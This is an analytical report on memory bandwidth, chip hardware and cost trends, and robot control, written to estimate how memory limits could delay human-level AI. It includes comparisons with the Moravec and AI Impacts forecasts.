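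SRAM's serious drawback is its low capacity. An SRAM cell needs six transistors to store one bit, while a DRAM cell needs one transistor and a capacitor. According to Patel and Singh, Groq's first chips had to work in groups of about 576 to serve a 70-billion-parameter model. Even with Groq 3 chips, a brain-scale store would fill nearly 800 racks, compared with five racks of Rubins.

Cerebras reaches similar speeds with far fewer, far larger chips. Cerebras (2026) reports more than 4,400 tokens a second for one user of gpt-oss-120B on the CS-4, a rack of three wafers. But a brain-scale store would fill about 760 of these racks, nearly as many racks as it would need with Groq chips. Four-bit parameters would halve all these hardware counts.

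Generating tokens faster for one user also reduces total output. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reports that a full Groq rack can generate 11,000 tokens a second with Gemma 4, enough for about three users at the measured speed. A data centre becomes less efficient overall as it moves more work from GPUs to Groq chips, so GPUs remain the better choice when customers can wait.

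### Cannell's argument from geometry

Cannell, replying to Erdil, attributed the imbalance to geometry. A flat chip's arithmetic circuits fill its area, but its connections to the outside run through its edge, so doubling its width and length quadruples the arithmetic and only doubles the connections. In a three-dimensional machine such as a brain, computation fills the volume and connections cross the surface, so doubling every dimension multiplies computation by eight and connections by four. Cannell thought that start-ups betting on large SRAM chips had overlooked this, and that brain-like hardware was still about a decade away.

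Current chips fit the pattern. A Rubin reads its memory about six times as fast as it exchanges data with its neighbours. The ratio is 60 for a Groq 3 chip, according to NVIDIA's specifications. A Cerebras wafer reads its memory at 43.2 petabytes a second, but its outside connections carry only 2.4 terabits (0.3 terabytes) a second, a ratio of 144,000.

How much this slows a computation depends on what data has to leave the wafer. Llama-405B passes a list of 16,384 numbers from layer to layer, which at two bytes each would take a tenth of a microsecond to leave the wafer. A brain simulation in which each process sends impulses to thousands of others would be slowed much more.

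Cannell's doubts about the SRAM companies have held up less well. Patel and Singh report that NVIDIA agreed in December 2025 to license Groq's technology for about $20 billion, and that OpenAI ordered more than $10 billion of computing from Cerebras a month later. The designs work, but they are still a poor way to store a very large model.

Stacking memory on a processor partly avoids the geometric limit on bandwidth. If a layer of memory lies face to face with the processor, the connections run through the whole face, so their number grows with the area, as the amount of arithmetic does. But each further layer adds capacity without enlarging the face that all the data must cross, so the bandwidth per stored byte falls. Heat also has to escape through the surface.

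Dayo, Drewes and colleagues (2026) compare four kinds of memory in *3D Long-Term Memories (LtRAMs) for Model-Resident Inference Architectures*. Where the memory is stacked, they assume a single bonded layer. Several layers would need coarser wiring and would be hard to cool. The table gives each memory's capacity and bandwidth per unit of area relative to HBM4, the power needed to read at full speed across an 800-square-millimetre chip, and the best batch size for one model, Llama 4 Scout.

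| Memory | Capacity per area | Bandwidth per area | Power at full speed | Best batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | 1 | 1 | 14 W | 64 |
| SRAM | 1/50 | 35 | 28 W | 8 |
| Stacked DRAM (TSMC) | 1/37 | 400 | 1,640 W | 2 |
| FeNOR (projected) | 1/8 | 230 | 18 W | 2 |

The stacked DRAM has hundreds of times the bandwidth of HBM4 but a small fraction of its capacity. Running it at full speed would also take more power than an entire B200, which is rated at about 1,000 watts. Stacking therefore improves the trade-off between capacity and speed but doesn't remove it.

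Faster memory also weakens the economies of scale Erdil describes. With HBM4, 64 users should share each memory read for the best results, but with stacked DRAM only two need to. If stacked DRAM became cheap, the extra cost of running a model for one person instead of sharing it would be much smaller than it is now.

Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on its wafers in the CS-6, two generations away. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that logic and memory already fill the wafer, so Cerebras can't add more of one without giving up some of the other.

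### Arithmetic inside the memory

The other way around the geometric limit is to do the arithmetic inside the memory, so that only the results have to leave it. Many banks in a DRAM chip can open rows at once, but the wires to the processor carry only part of the data the banks could deliver. Small arithmetic units beside the banks can use the rest. According to Patel and Singh, Samsung's HBM-PIM reaches 4.92 terabytes a second this way, four times the 1.23 that the same memory can send to a processor.

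SK Hynix's version has 1 terabyte a second of internal bandwidth per chip. A prototype card with several of these chips generates about 330 tokens a second for one user with OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. To match that speed, an ordinary processor storing each parameter in two bytes would have to read 4.4 terabytes a second from memory, which is more than an H100 can.

The arithmetic units take up space that could have held memory, so these chips store less. They can also do little arithmetic, so designers generally intend them to work alongside GPUs. When reads are scattered, these chips avoid sending the processor 31 unwanted bytes with each useful one, but they still have to open a memory row for each read.

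Shorter distances save power as well. Patel and Singh cite an estimate of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from separate DRAM, compared with a few picojoules for a calculation on the chip. At that energy per fetch, one fetch for each of a brain's 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second would use 130 to 260 kilowatts, while a brain uses about 20 watts. The estimate is for an older manufacturing process, and current HBM should use less energy per fetch.

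### Storing parameters that rarely change

Most memory is as easy to write as to read, but a finished language model doesn't need easy writing because its parameters no longer change. Designers can give up fast writing to get more capacity or faster reading, and Taalas has given up writing almost completely. Its first chip, the HC1, has the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), Bajic says that a single transistor stores a four-bit parameter and multiplies by it. The chip measures 815 square millimetres and its card uses about 200 watts.

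Taalas measured its HC1 chip generating 17,000 tokens a second for one user. If each token uses all 8 billion parameters once, the chip uses parameters 136 trillion times a second, more than the 100 trillion synaptic events a second in a brain-scale network whose neurons each fire once a second. Each use takes about 1.5 picojoules, twice the highest estimate per synaptic event in real brains that Senk and colleagues cite.

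A single HC1 card can already match a brain's traffic, but it uses 8 billion connections 17,000 times a second, whereas a brain uses 100 trillion connections about once a second. At the HC1's density, 100 trillion parameters would take 12,500 chips. Taalas expects its next generation to hold 20 billion parameters per chip, which would cut that to 5,000. The company also says a few tens of chips will be enough for models with trillions of parameters, but at 20 billion per chip, even one trillion parameters would take 50 chips.

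A new model requires a new chip, but Taalas changes only two metal layers of the design, which takes about two months. Customers can make small adjustments through extra parameters in the chip's SRAM. A commenter on Erdil's post had imagined something similar, a chip with spare transistors that its owner could write once to add updates.

*AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) reports that AMD has bought Taalas, an AI chip developer, for up to $2.9 billion and wants to use Taalas's chips alongside ordinary GPUs, but that AMD has not said when products will appear.

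Flash memory, used in solid-state disks, is a less drastic choice. It is slow to write and wears out with repeated writing, but it stores data densely and keeps it without power. Dayo and colleagues would like a version that processors could read as quickly as SRAM. Their example is FeNOR, a relative of flash that EMD Electronics is developing. If it meets the company's projections, it will hold about six times as much as SRAM in the same area and have more than six times the bandwidth. It would also read as little as four bytes at a time from a very large number of places at once, which is what reading scattered synapses requires.

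Such memory would suit an AI that has finished learning, but Byrnes expects human-level AI to keep learning as it works. A brain-like system that changed each connection with every use would write to each one about 30 million times a year. It would have to collect its changes in DRAM and copy them to the long-term store only occasionally.

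## Whether large models can control a body in real time

A robot that carries its own computer can't share each read of the parameters among many users, as a chatbot can. Its actions may also be wrong if they come too late, because the surroundings have changed. Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026), in *Where Does a Robot Think*, note that these constraints reverse the usual order of design. Language-model developers train the best model they can and then find hardware to run it, while robot makers start with the hardware a robot can carry and build a model to fit.

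Power severely limits the computer a robot can carry. A humanoid robot stores about 2 kilowatt-hours in its battery and uses a few hundred watts in normal motion. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, which Chiam and colleagues consider the best computer for robots, uses 40 to 130 watts. One Blackwell data-centre GPU uses 1,200 to 1,400 watts and needs liquid cooling. A Thor has 128 gigabytes of memory, so storing a brain-scale 100 terabytes would take about 780 of them. They would use 31 to 100 kilowatts and drain the battery in one to four minutes. Premise 3 is therefore true at any read rate for a brain-scale mind that has to fit inside a robot, but because of memory capacity and power rather than bandwidth.

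### How large a model the control rate allows

If a robot reads its whole model once per decision, bandwidth limits the size of the model:

largest model = bandwidth ÷ decisions per second

Ten decisions a second is about as fast as people can recognise images. Keeping a joint steady might take up to 1,000 motor corrections a second. The table gives the largest model that can run at these two rates and one in between, assuming four-bit parameters. The L4 is a small data-centre card with 24 gigabytes of memory. "C" marks the cells where memory capacity limits model size.

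| Hardware | Bandwidth | 10 per second | 100 per second | 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end phone | 77 GB/s | 15 billion | 1.5 billion | 150 million |
| L4 | 300 GB/s | 48 billion (C) | 6 billion | 600 million |
| H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 160 billion (C) | 67 billion | 6.7 billion |

According to Chiam and colleagues, most leading robot models have between 5 and 14 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, the phone could read such a model from memory 11 to 31 times a second, and the L4 could read it 43 to 120 times a second.

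These limits are optimistic, because a language model produces only one token per read and an action may take several. Patel and Singh calculate that an 8-billion-parameter model on the phone would produce 19 tokens a second, or about two tokens per decision at ten decisions a second. That could be enough to pick an action from a short list, but not to reason about it first. At the same decision rate, a brain-scale model in a data centre would produce between one and nine tokens per decision, based on the earlier estimate of 10 to 94 tokens a second.

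### What real chips achieve with one stream

*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, a study from May 2026, tested how accurate such estimates are. It ran three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four NVIDIA chips, producing one token at a time for one user. It compared the measured time per token with the time the chip would need to read the parameters and the key-value cache at its rated bandwidth. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, with a context of 2,048 tokens.

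| Chip | Rated bandwidth | Share reached |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 GB/s | 81% |
| L40S | 864 GB/s | 72% |
| A100 | 2,039 GB/s | 31% |
| H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 27% |

The study attributes this to the time it takes to start work on the GPU. A GPU computes each layer by running a series of small programs, and the CPU has to launch each one. A launch takes about as long for a fast GPU as for a slow one. The L4 spends so long reading memory that launch time hardly matters, but an H100 finishes each program quickly and then waits for the next.

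To check this, the study used CUDA Graphs, a feature that records the sequence of programs and launches it in one go. Over ten sessions, this cut the H100's average time per token from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds, a 1.26-fold speed-up. The L4 became only 3% faster, as expected under this explanation.

But launches account for only part of the gap. The H100 took 14.8 milliseconds per token, about 10 more than it would need at its rated bandwidth. CUDA Graphs removed only 3 of those milliseconds, leaving the H100 at less than 40% of its rated bandwidth. One of the study's diagrams attributes 11 of the 14.8 milliseconds to launches, which doesn't fit the study's own experiment.

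Estimates made from peak bandwidth are roughly right for slow chips and much too high for fast ones. The H100 has 11 times the bandwidth of the L4 but produced tokens only about 4.4 times as fast. Correcting for this would lower the H100's limit at 100 decisions a second, in the table of model sizes, from 67 billion parameters to about 20 billion. With this software, 1,000 corrections a second may be out of reach. Even with CUDA Graphs, the H100 took about 7 milliseconds longer per token than reading at full speed would take. If that extra time stayed the same for smaller models with as many layers, none of them could exceed about 140 tokens a second.

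Better software or different hardware can remove much of this loss. Taalas's chip generates 17,000 tokens a second, which would allow 17 tokens per correction at 1,000 corrections a second. The chip uses 200 watts, which a humanoid could perhaps supply.

Software also affects how much a robot gains from compression. Reducing Qwen's parameters from 16 bits to about four should make it almost four times as fast on an L4, but one program cut the time per token only from 62.3 to 59.4 milliseconds. Another cut it to 45.2, and a third, tuned for the L4's generation of chips, cut it to 17.4. That is 58 tokens a second, or about six per decision for a robot that makes ten decisions a second.

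### A slow planner above a fast controller

Robot makers commonly avoid the problem by using two models. A large planner interprets the scene and makes a plan, and a small controller turns the plan into movement. According to Chiam and colleagues, the planner updates a few times a second and the controller hundreds of times. The controller follows the latest plan until a new one arrives.

Dividing the work between a slow planner and a fast controller greatly increases the size of the largest model a robot can use. If the robot's memory delivers 300 gigabytes a second, a single model that must run 200 times a second can take up at most 1.5 gigabytes. A 0.1-gigabyte controller running at that rate uses 20 gigabytes a second. The remaining 280 are enough to read the parameters of a 56-gigabyte planner five times a second, provided the robot has enough memory to hold it.

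The planner can also run on hardware outside the robot. Physical Intelligence runs its 5-billion-parameter π0.7 on an external H100, while Figure, which makes humanoids, runs its Helix model entirely on the robot. NVIDIA's 14-billion-parameter DreamZero needs two data-centre GPUs to produce about seven outputs a second, and would produce less than one a second on a Thor.

DreamZero can tolerate some delay because each output covers the robot's next 1.6 seconds of motion. Chiam and colleagues found that one B300, a recent data-centre GPU, could serve seven robots in turn without any of them running out of instructions. 99% of replies came within 1.16 seconds, assuming a network round trip of 10 milliseconds. To reach this speed, they simplified how DreamZero generates its output but did not retrain it, so they don't know how well the robots would have done their tasks.

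The DreamZero test also shows that arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, can limit a robot model's speed. DreamZero generates a video predicting what will happen and works out the action from that. It processes thousands of video tokens together, so the GPU does thousands of calculations with each parameter it reads. These calculations take longer than the reads, so sharing the reads among several robots would gain nothing.

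Models that choose actions without generating video are closer to the boundary between being limited by arithmetic and being limited by memory bandwidth. They process up to a few hundred tokens for each camera image. With two-byte parameters, they do up to a few hundred operations for each byte of parameters read, close to the 300 that an H100 can do in the time it takes to read a byte. Chiam and colleagues describe these models as limited by arithmetic in one passage and by bandwidth in another. Either could be true, depending on the model and the chip. Where bandwidth is the limit, robots served from one data centre can share each read of the parameters, as chatbot users do.

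Running the planner remotely makes the robot depend on its wireless connection. Moving between access points can interrupt the connection for longer than the robot can wait, so it needs an onboard controller that can keep it safe without the planner.

The human body divides the work in a similar way, with spinal reflexes as the fast loop. The knee-jerk is five to ten times as fast as a deliberate response, while the fast loop in two-speed robots is roughly a hundred times as fast as the slow one. The resemblance is loose, since a reflex responds to a stretched muscle while many robot controllers also use camera images. But in both cases the fast loop draws on very little memory.

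General language models may take over the planning. Epoch AI expects them to play a growing role in understanding tasks and keeping track of progress, and notes that Figure already uses OpenAI's models this way. Anthropic found in tests that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise an already trained controller.

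### The robot tests of November 2026

In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), nine language models each controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model had five practice runs, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

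OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor.

The 61 successes are not evidence that a large model can react to a changing world in time. According to Laurente-Ticong's report, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, the models controlled the robot by writing code while a separate controller kept it balanced, and the robot moved for only a small fraction of each session. The report does not specify whether the simulated clock stopped while a model was thinking. If it did, thinking speed made no difference, and if it did not, the robot spent most of its time standing still in front of objects that mostly stayed where they were.

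The failures also provide little evidence about speed, because faster memory wouldn't obviously help a model that can't grasp objects. None of the models got any laundry into the washing machine, and they loaded only five dishes in 90 attempts. Every time a model succeeded in moving a box to a shelf, it squeezed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers.

The physical world can't be paused while a model computes, and large models are slow. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* says that GPT-6 Astra, the September version, pauses for seconds to think about its next movement. In DrivingBench, a test from the same month, the model drove a Toyota Corolla around a course of about 150 metres in a car park. Playtech's *Cercetătorii au lăsat GPT-6 Astra, Grok și Claude să conducă o mașină* gives its average speed as 1.5 kilometres an hour,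 slower than a walk. According to AutoSpies' *Researchers Find that AI Models Struggle With Even The Most Basic Driving*, the cars in this test kept stopping because the commands had to travel over a wireless hotspot to distant data centres.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two language models above every specialised robot model, but both are still slow and expensive. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model fully finishes one in ten, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. The 30 minutes appear to include failed attempts, so a single attempt probably takes about three minutes.

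Some of the delay comes from the way engineers connect the model to the robot. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with robot arms. At first it succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then let Astra adjust movement speed and send several commands without waiting for another model response after each one. The model succeeded in all ten attempts, the median time fell to 4 minutes, and the average cost fell from $164 to $13.

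Four minutes is still a long time for three bottles, and generating tokens faster would probably help. OpenAI's standard service runs GPT-6 Astra at 45 to 49 tokens a second, which would allow fewer than five tokens per decision at ten decisions a second. GPT-5.6 Sol reaches 750 tokens a second on Cerebras wafers, which would allow 75 per decision, enough for a sentence or two of reasoning if the network added no delay.

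Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, announced on 10 November, is better evidence about real time because it was used on active production lines. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz plants. A humanoid called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed, with a success rate of 96%. Gemini Robotics 2.5 also used two models, one to reason about the workflow and one to move the arms and hands, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). Infobae doesn't give either model's rate or the time per tray, so we can't tell whether the robot worked as fast as a person. The task is also repetitive, which suits a small, fast model that rarely has to wait for a plan.

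Longer jobs are much harder. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports on Robots' Last Exam, a test published on 28 November with 16 complete workflows in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses and other workplaces. When the models controlled free-floating grippers and a movable camera, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five workflows. When they controlled a simulated robot with a body and two arms, none of the nine models finished any. The same models took both versions of the test, so slow memory probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

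## Hardware trends and the forecasts built on them

A robot's onboard computer improves only as fast as individual chips do, but a rich company can also buy more chips. Estimates of how long a memory limit would delay human-level AI therefore depend on which hardware trend the forecaster extends.

### Growth per chip

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 AI chips used between 2010 and 2023. Their arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth each took about four years to double. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows 20-fold in ten years, and memory capacity and bandwidth grow less than sixfold.

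All of these have grown faster since, but arithmetic is still ahead. The table compares Nvidia's H100 of 2022 with its Rubin of 2026. The chips' headline speeds are measured with numbers of different bit lengths, so the table counts four 4-bit operations as one 16-bit operation, which is how Epoch AI compares chips.

| | H100 | Rubin | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (16-bit operations a second) | 1 quadrillion | 12.5 quadrillion | 1.9-fold |
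| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 1.55-fold |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 288 GB | 1.4-fold |
| Links to other chips | 0.9 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 1.35-fold |

These rates come from only two chips, and bandwidth improves in jumps. Nvidia's GB300, which began shipping in 2025, has 50% more arithmetic speed and 54% more memory than the GB200 before it, but the same bandwidth.

Latency has improved far less than bandwidth. Manufacturers raise bandwidth by adding wires and memory banks that work in parallel, which doesn't make any single read faster. HBM has more bandwidth than ordinary DRAM, but its latency is no lower. A program that follows one long chain of scattered reads would therefore gain little from better chips, though a brain simulation has few such chains.

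### Growth per dollar

Chips have become more expensive as well as faster. Epoch AI finds that the arithmetic speed a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. It doesn't give the same trend for memory, but it does rate each chip's arithmetic per dollar against an H100 costing $26,000. Combining those ratings with the chips' speeds gives their approximate prices, which we can use to calculate how much memory a dollar buys for each chip.

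| Chip | Approximate price in 2025 dollars | Arithmetic per dollar (H100 = 1) | Bandwidth per dollar | Capacity per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (bought in 2023) | $13,000 | 0.64 | 160 MB/s | 6.2 MB |
| H100 (bought in 2025) | $26,000 | 1.00 | 130 MB/s | 3.1 MB |
| GB200 | $37,000 | 1.76 | 210 MB/s | 5.0 MB |
| GB300 | $42,000 | 2.33 | 190 MB/s | 6.8 MB |

From the A100 to the GB300, arithmetic per dollar grew 3.6-fold, memory bandwidth per dollar 1.2-fold and memory capacity per dollar 1.1-fold. The H100 was a worse buy than the A100 for anyone who mainly needed memory. These figures use Epoch AI's estimates of what buyers paid for the chips alone. Actual prices vary between customers, but small price errors would not explain such a large gap between arithmetic and memory.

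At these prices, holding a brain-scale 100 terabytes would take about 350 GB300s costing about $15 million, compared with $32 million for 1,250 H100s. Reading all 100 terabytes 1,000 times a second would take 12,500 GB300s and cost about $530 million.

Complete systems have improved faster than bandwidth per dollar suggests. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) combines chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs AI agents. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has a stored context of 262,000 tokens. It accounts for bandwidth, memory size, links between chips and support for number formats with fewer bits. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the findings, says that the world's total capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while 8-bit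 arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

On this index, a GB300 scores eight times as high as Nvidia's H200, although it has only 1.7 times the bandwidth. It also has twice the memory, which leaves more room for users' contexts once the parameters are stored. Rubin scores only 2.2 times as high as the GB300. It has 3.3 times the arithmetic speed, 2.4 times the bandwidth and the same amount of memory, so its score rises by about as much as its bandwidth. The index measures potential performance, and the GB300 reached about half of its potential in a test with the language model Kimi K3.

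### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory became much more expensive in 2026. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint showing that DRAM that once cost 20 to 30 cents per gigabit now costs about $2, and that HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory, is heading toward $4. The cost of 100 terabytes (800,000 gigabits) of ordinary DRAM has therefore risen from about $200,000 to $1.6 million, and the same amount of HBM4 would cost $3.2 million at $4 per gigabit.

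The rise in memory prices matters more to someone who wants to run human-level AI at home than to an AI company, which can easily pay an extra million dollars or so. One 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, a common kind of PC memory, cost $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 by September 2026. Fifty of these chips hold 100 gigabytes, Byrnes's revised estimate of what a human-level AI would have to store. They would have cost $435 before the rise and $2,400 after it.

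Most of the demand comes from AI. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used over 90% of the HBM produced in 2025, and that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and the end of 2025. Supply has been slow to respond. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, but shipments grew by only about 4%.

The market research firm TrendForce estimates in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that DRAM and flash will make up 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending rises by half. If so, spending on memory will more than double in 2027, and spending on everything else will fall by about 9%.

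Forecasters disagree about when the memory shortage will end. According to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*, manufacturers expect it to last until 2029 or 2030, while TrendForce expects prices to stabilise in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028, when new factories open. Manufacturers have an incentive to predict a long shortage, because it encourages customers to accept high prices now.

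### How many brains the world's chips could run

The total bandwidth of the world's AI chips has grown much faster than the bandwidth of any one chip. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022, apparently up to the end of 2025, have a combined bandwidth of 70 million terabytes a second, and that this total has been growing 4.1-fold a year. It multiplied the number of chips shipped each quarter by the bandwidth on their data sheets. The main difficulty was that Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch AI had to estimate how quickly customers switched from one to the other. Its tests of the data gave a range of 68 to 75 million terabytes a second, and annual growth of 4.0- to 4.5-fold.

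We can divide this total by the competing estimates of what a human-level AI needs, but the chips must also have enough memory to hold what each AI stores. AI chips of these generations take 24 to 39 milliseconds to read their whole memory, so a combined bandwidth of 70 million terabytes a second implies a combined memory of roughly 2 million terabytes.

| Requirement for one human-level AI | Bandwidth needed | Number the bandwidth allows | Number the memory can hold |
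|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 PB, read 1,000 times a second (the LessWrong engineer) | 2.5 million TB/s | 28 | 800 |
| 100 TB, read 1,000 times a second | 100,000 TB/s | 700 | 20,000 |
| 100 TB, read once a second | 100 TB/s | 700,000 | 20,000 |
| 100 GB, read 10 times a second (Byrnes, 2024) | 1 TB/s | 70 million | 20 million |
| 10 GB, read 100 times a second (Byrnes, 2023) | 1 TB/s | 70 million | 200 million |

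The smaller number in each row is the limit on how many human-level AIs the world's AI chips could run. It ranges from 28 to 70 million, depending on which estimate of the requirements is right. For a brain-scale store read at the brain's own rate, memory capacity limits the number to about 20,000.

Most of these counts are too high. The total includes chips that are broken, retired or still waiting for a data centre. It leaves out Groq and Cerebras, but their chips hold so little data that this hardly affects the capacity column. Real systems also fall well short of their rated bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared its model of language-model speeds with 111 test runs on Nvidia chips and found that the chips achieved about 30% of their rated bandwidth, partly because they also had to exchange data. At that rate, the count of 28 AIs falls to eight.

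The world's chips could hold even fewer copies of a brain, because its connections are scattered. With an address stored for every synapse, a brain-scale network takes up 600 terabytes, so the chips could hold about 3,300 copies. Each copy would need about 7,000 terabytes a second for the scattered updates estimated earlier. The chips have enough bandwidth for 10,000 copies at that rate, so memory capacity remains the tighter limit.

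Total bandwidth may not keep growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the bandwidth added each quarter settles at the same growth rate, total bandwidth will eventually grow only 2.5-fold a year too.

### Moravec's forecast for the 2020s

Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) expected computers powerful enough for humanlike robots to appear in the 2020s. He thought human-level machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, for example when their "brains" cost about $1,000. He thought a brain needs 100 million megabytes of memory. Reading all of it once a second would take a bandwidth of 100 terabytes a second.

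For $1,000, one could buy about a forty-second of a GB300, if Nvidia sold them in pieces.

| | Moravec's requirement | What $1,000 of a GB300 provides | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100 million MIPS | 89 million MIPS | 1.1-fold |
| Memory | 100 million MB | 6,800 MB | 15,000-fold |
| Bandwidth | 100 TB/s | 0.19 TB/s | 530-fold |

Moravec's forecast for speed was remarkably good, though the comparison favors him because it counts one 16-bit operation as one instruction. A graphics processor also reaches this speed only when it does the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, while Moravec had general-purpose computers in mind. On the other hand, his $1,000 in 1998 is equivalent to roughly $2,000 today, and adjusting for this inflation would halve all three shortfalls.

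Moravec's forecast for memory was much too optimistic. Ordinary DRAM is cheaper than a GB300's memory, but at 2026 prices $1,000 buys only about 62 gigabytes, 1/1,600 of what he estimated a human brain needs. Even before the shortage, it would have bought about 500 gigabytes, or 1/200. If memory per dollar grew by 49% a year, as arithmetic per dollar has, closing the 1,600-fold gap would take about 18 years.

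Moravec wrongly assumed that memory and speed would stay in proportion. If customers had kept insisting on one megabyte per MIPS, a machine with 89 million MIPS would have 89 terabytes of memory. Buyers of AI chips accepted far less because training a language model, or serving many users from one copy, uses each parameter for many calculations every time the chip reads it.

Moravec also misjudged whether anyone would pay to run AI on expensive hardware. He estimated that the supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the power of a human mind, and he expected their successors a decade later to be more than powerful enough. But he thought nobody would waste a machine costing tens of millions of dollars on work that any person could do. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals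 Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Moravec was thinking of one machine doing one person's job, but an expensive machine can be worth buying if it serves thousands of customers at once.

### AI Impacts' forecast for communication

A 2015 forecast by AI Impacts is closer to the memory argument because it concerns the price of moving data. It priced traversed edges per second (TEPS), which the Graph500 benchmark measures. *The cost of TEPS* starts from Sequoia, a supercomputer that cost about $250 million. Spread over five years, that is $5,704 an hour, and cheap electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $395 an hour. Dividing the total by Sequoia's score of about 23,750 billion TEPS gives $0.26 per hour for each billion TEPS.

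At this price, handling as much traffic as a brain does would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts expected the price to fall tenfold every four years, which would bring the cost below $100 an hour, about what a well-paid worker costs, in seven to fourteen years, or between 2022 and 2029.

The same calculation works for the record of November 2025, when 8,192 H100s scored 410,000 billion TEPS.

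- Chips: 8,192 × $26,000 = $213 million, or about $4,860 an hour over five years.
- Electricity: at 700 watts per chip and 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, about $290 an hour.
- Price: $5,150 ÷ 410,000 = about 1.3 cents per hour for each billion TEPS.

The price fell 20-fold in eleven years, whereas AI Impacts' rate would have given a fall of more than 500-fold. Matching the brain's traffic now costs between $230 and $8,000 an hour. Even the low estimate is still above $100, so the optimistic end of the forecast has failed. If the price keeps falling at the rate it has since 2014, tenfold every eight years or so, the low estimate will reach $100 around 2028 and the high one in the early 2040s.

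Even the 20-fold fall is somewhat overstated, because Epoch AI's $26,000 covers only the chip, while Sequoia's price covered a whole computer. If servers and networking add 50% to the chip's price, the fall is 14-fold.

AI Impacts had almost no history of TEPS scores, so it extended the price trend for arithmetic instead. It assumed that arithmetic per dollar grows tenfold every four years, but Epoch AI's 2023 study of AI chips found that tenfold growth takes about seven years. At that rate, arithmetic per dollar would improve 37-fold in eleven years, so most of the forecast's error came from overestimating how fast the price of arithmetic would fall.

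The rest came from assuming that communication would keep up with arithmetic. The top supercomputers that AI Impacts examined achieved one to two billion TEPS for every trillion arithmetic operations a second. LineShine does 2,198,000 trillion operations a second. It ranked second in the Graph500, behind an H100 cluster that scored 410,000 billion TEPS, so it achieved less than 0.2 billion TEPS for every trillion operations a second, although the two tests may not both have used the whole machine.

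Someone who rents the chips instead of buying them would see prices rise. Observer reports that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, agreed in 2026 to pay up to twice their original rate. AI Impacts' method assumes that a computer is worth nothing after five years, but during a shortage an old chip can rent for more than it did when new.

### What a memory limit would delay

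If human-level AI needs a thousand times as much bandwidth as estimates of the brain suggested, the world's total bandwidth would take about five years to grow by that factor at 4.1-fold a year, or seven and a half at 2.5-fold. The bandwidth of a single chip would take about 16 years at the rate from the H100 to Rubin, or 40 years at the rate Epoch AI measured up to 2023. The extra requirement could therefore delay human-level AI by a few years in a data centre and by decades in a robot.

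A company needs only one machine to build the first human-level AI, so the date depends mostly on how much money and hardware someone can gather in one place. Even the LessWrong engineer's figure of 2.5 million terabytes a second would take about 312,500 GB300s, costing $13 billion, or about eleven days of Nvidia's data-centre sales. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that leading machines already had more than 100,000 AI chips. So a lack of memory bandwidth could delay the first system by a few years at most, provided the chips can exchange data fast enough. The shortage might matter more during development, because researchers would have to run many experiments on machines of this size to get a working system.

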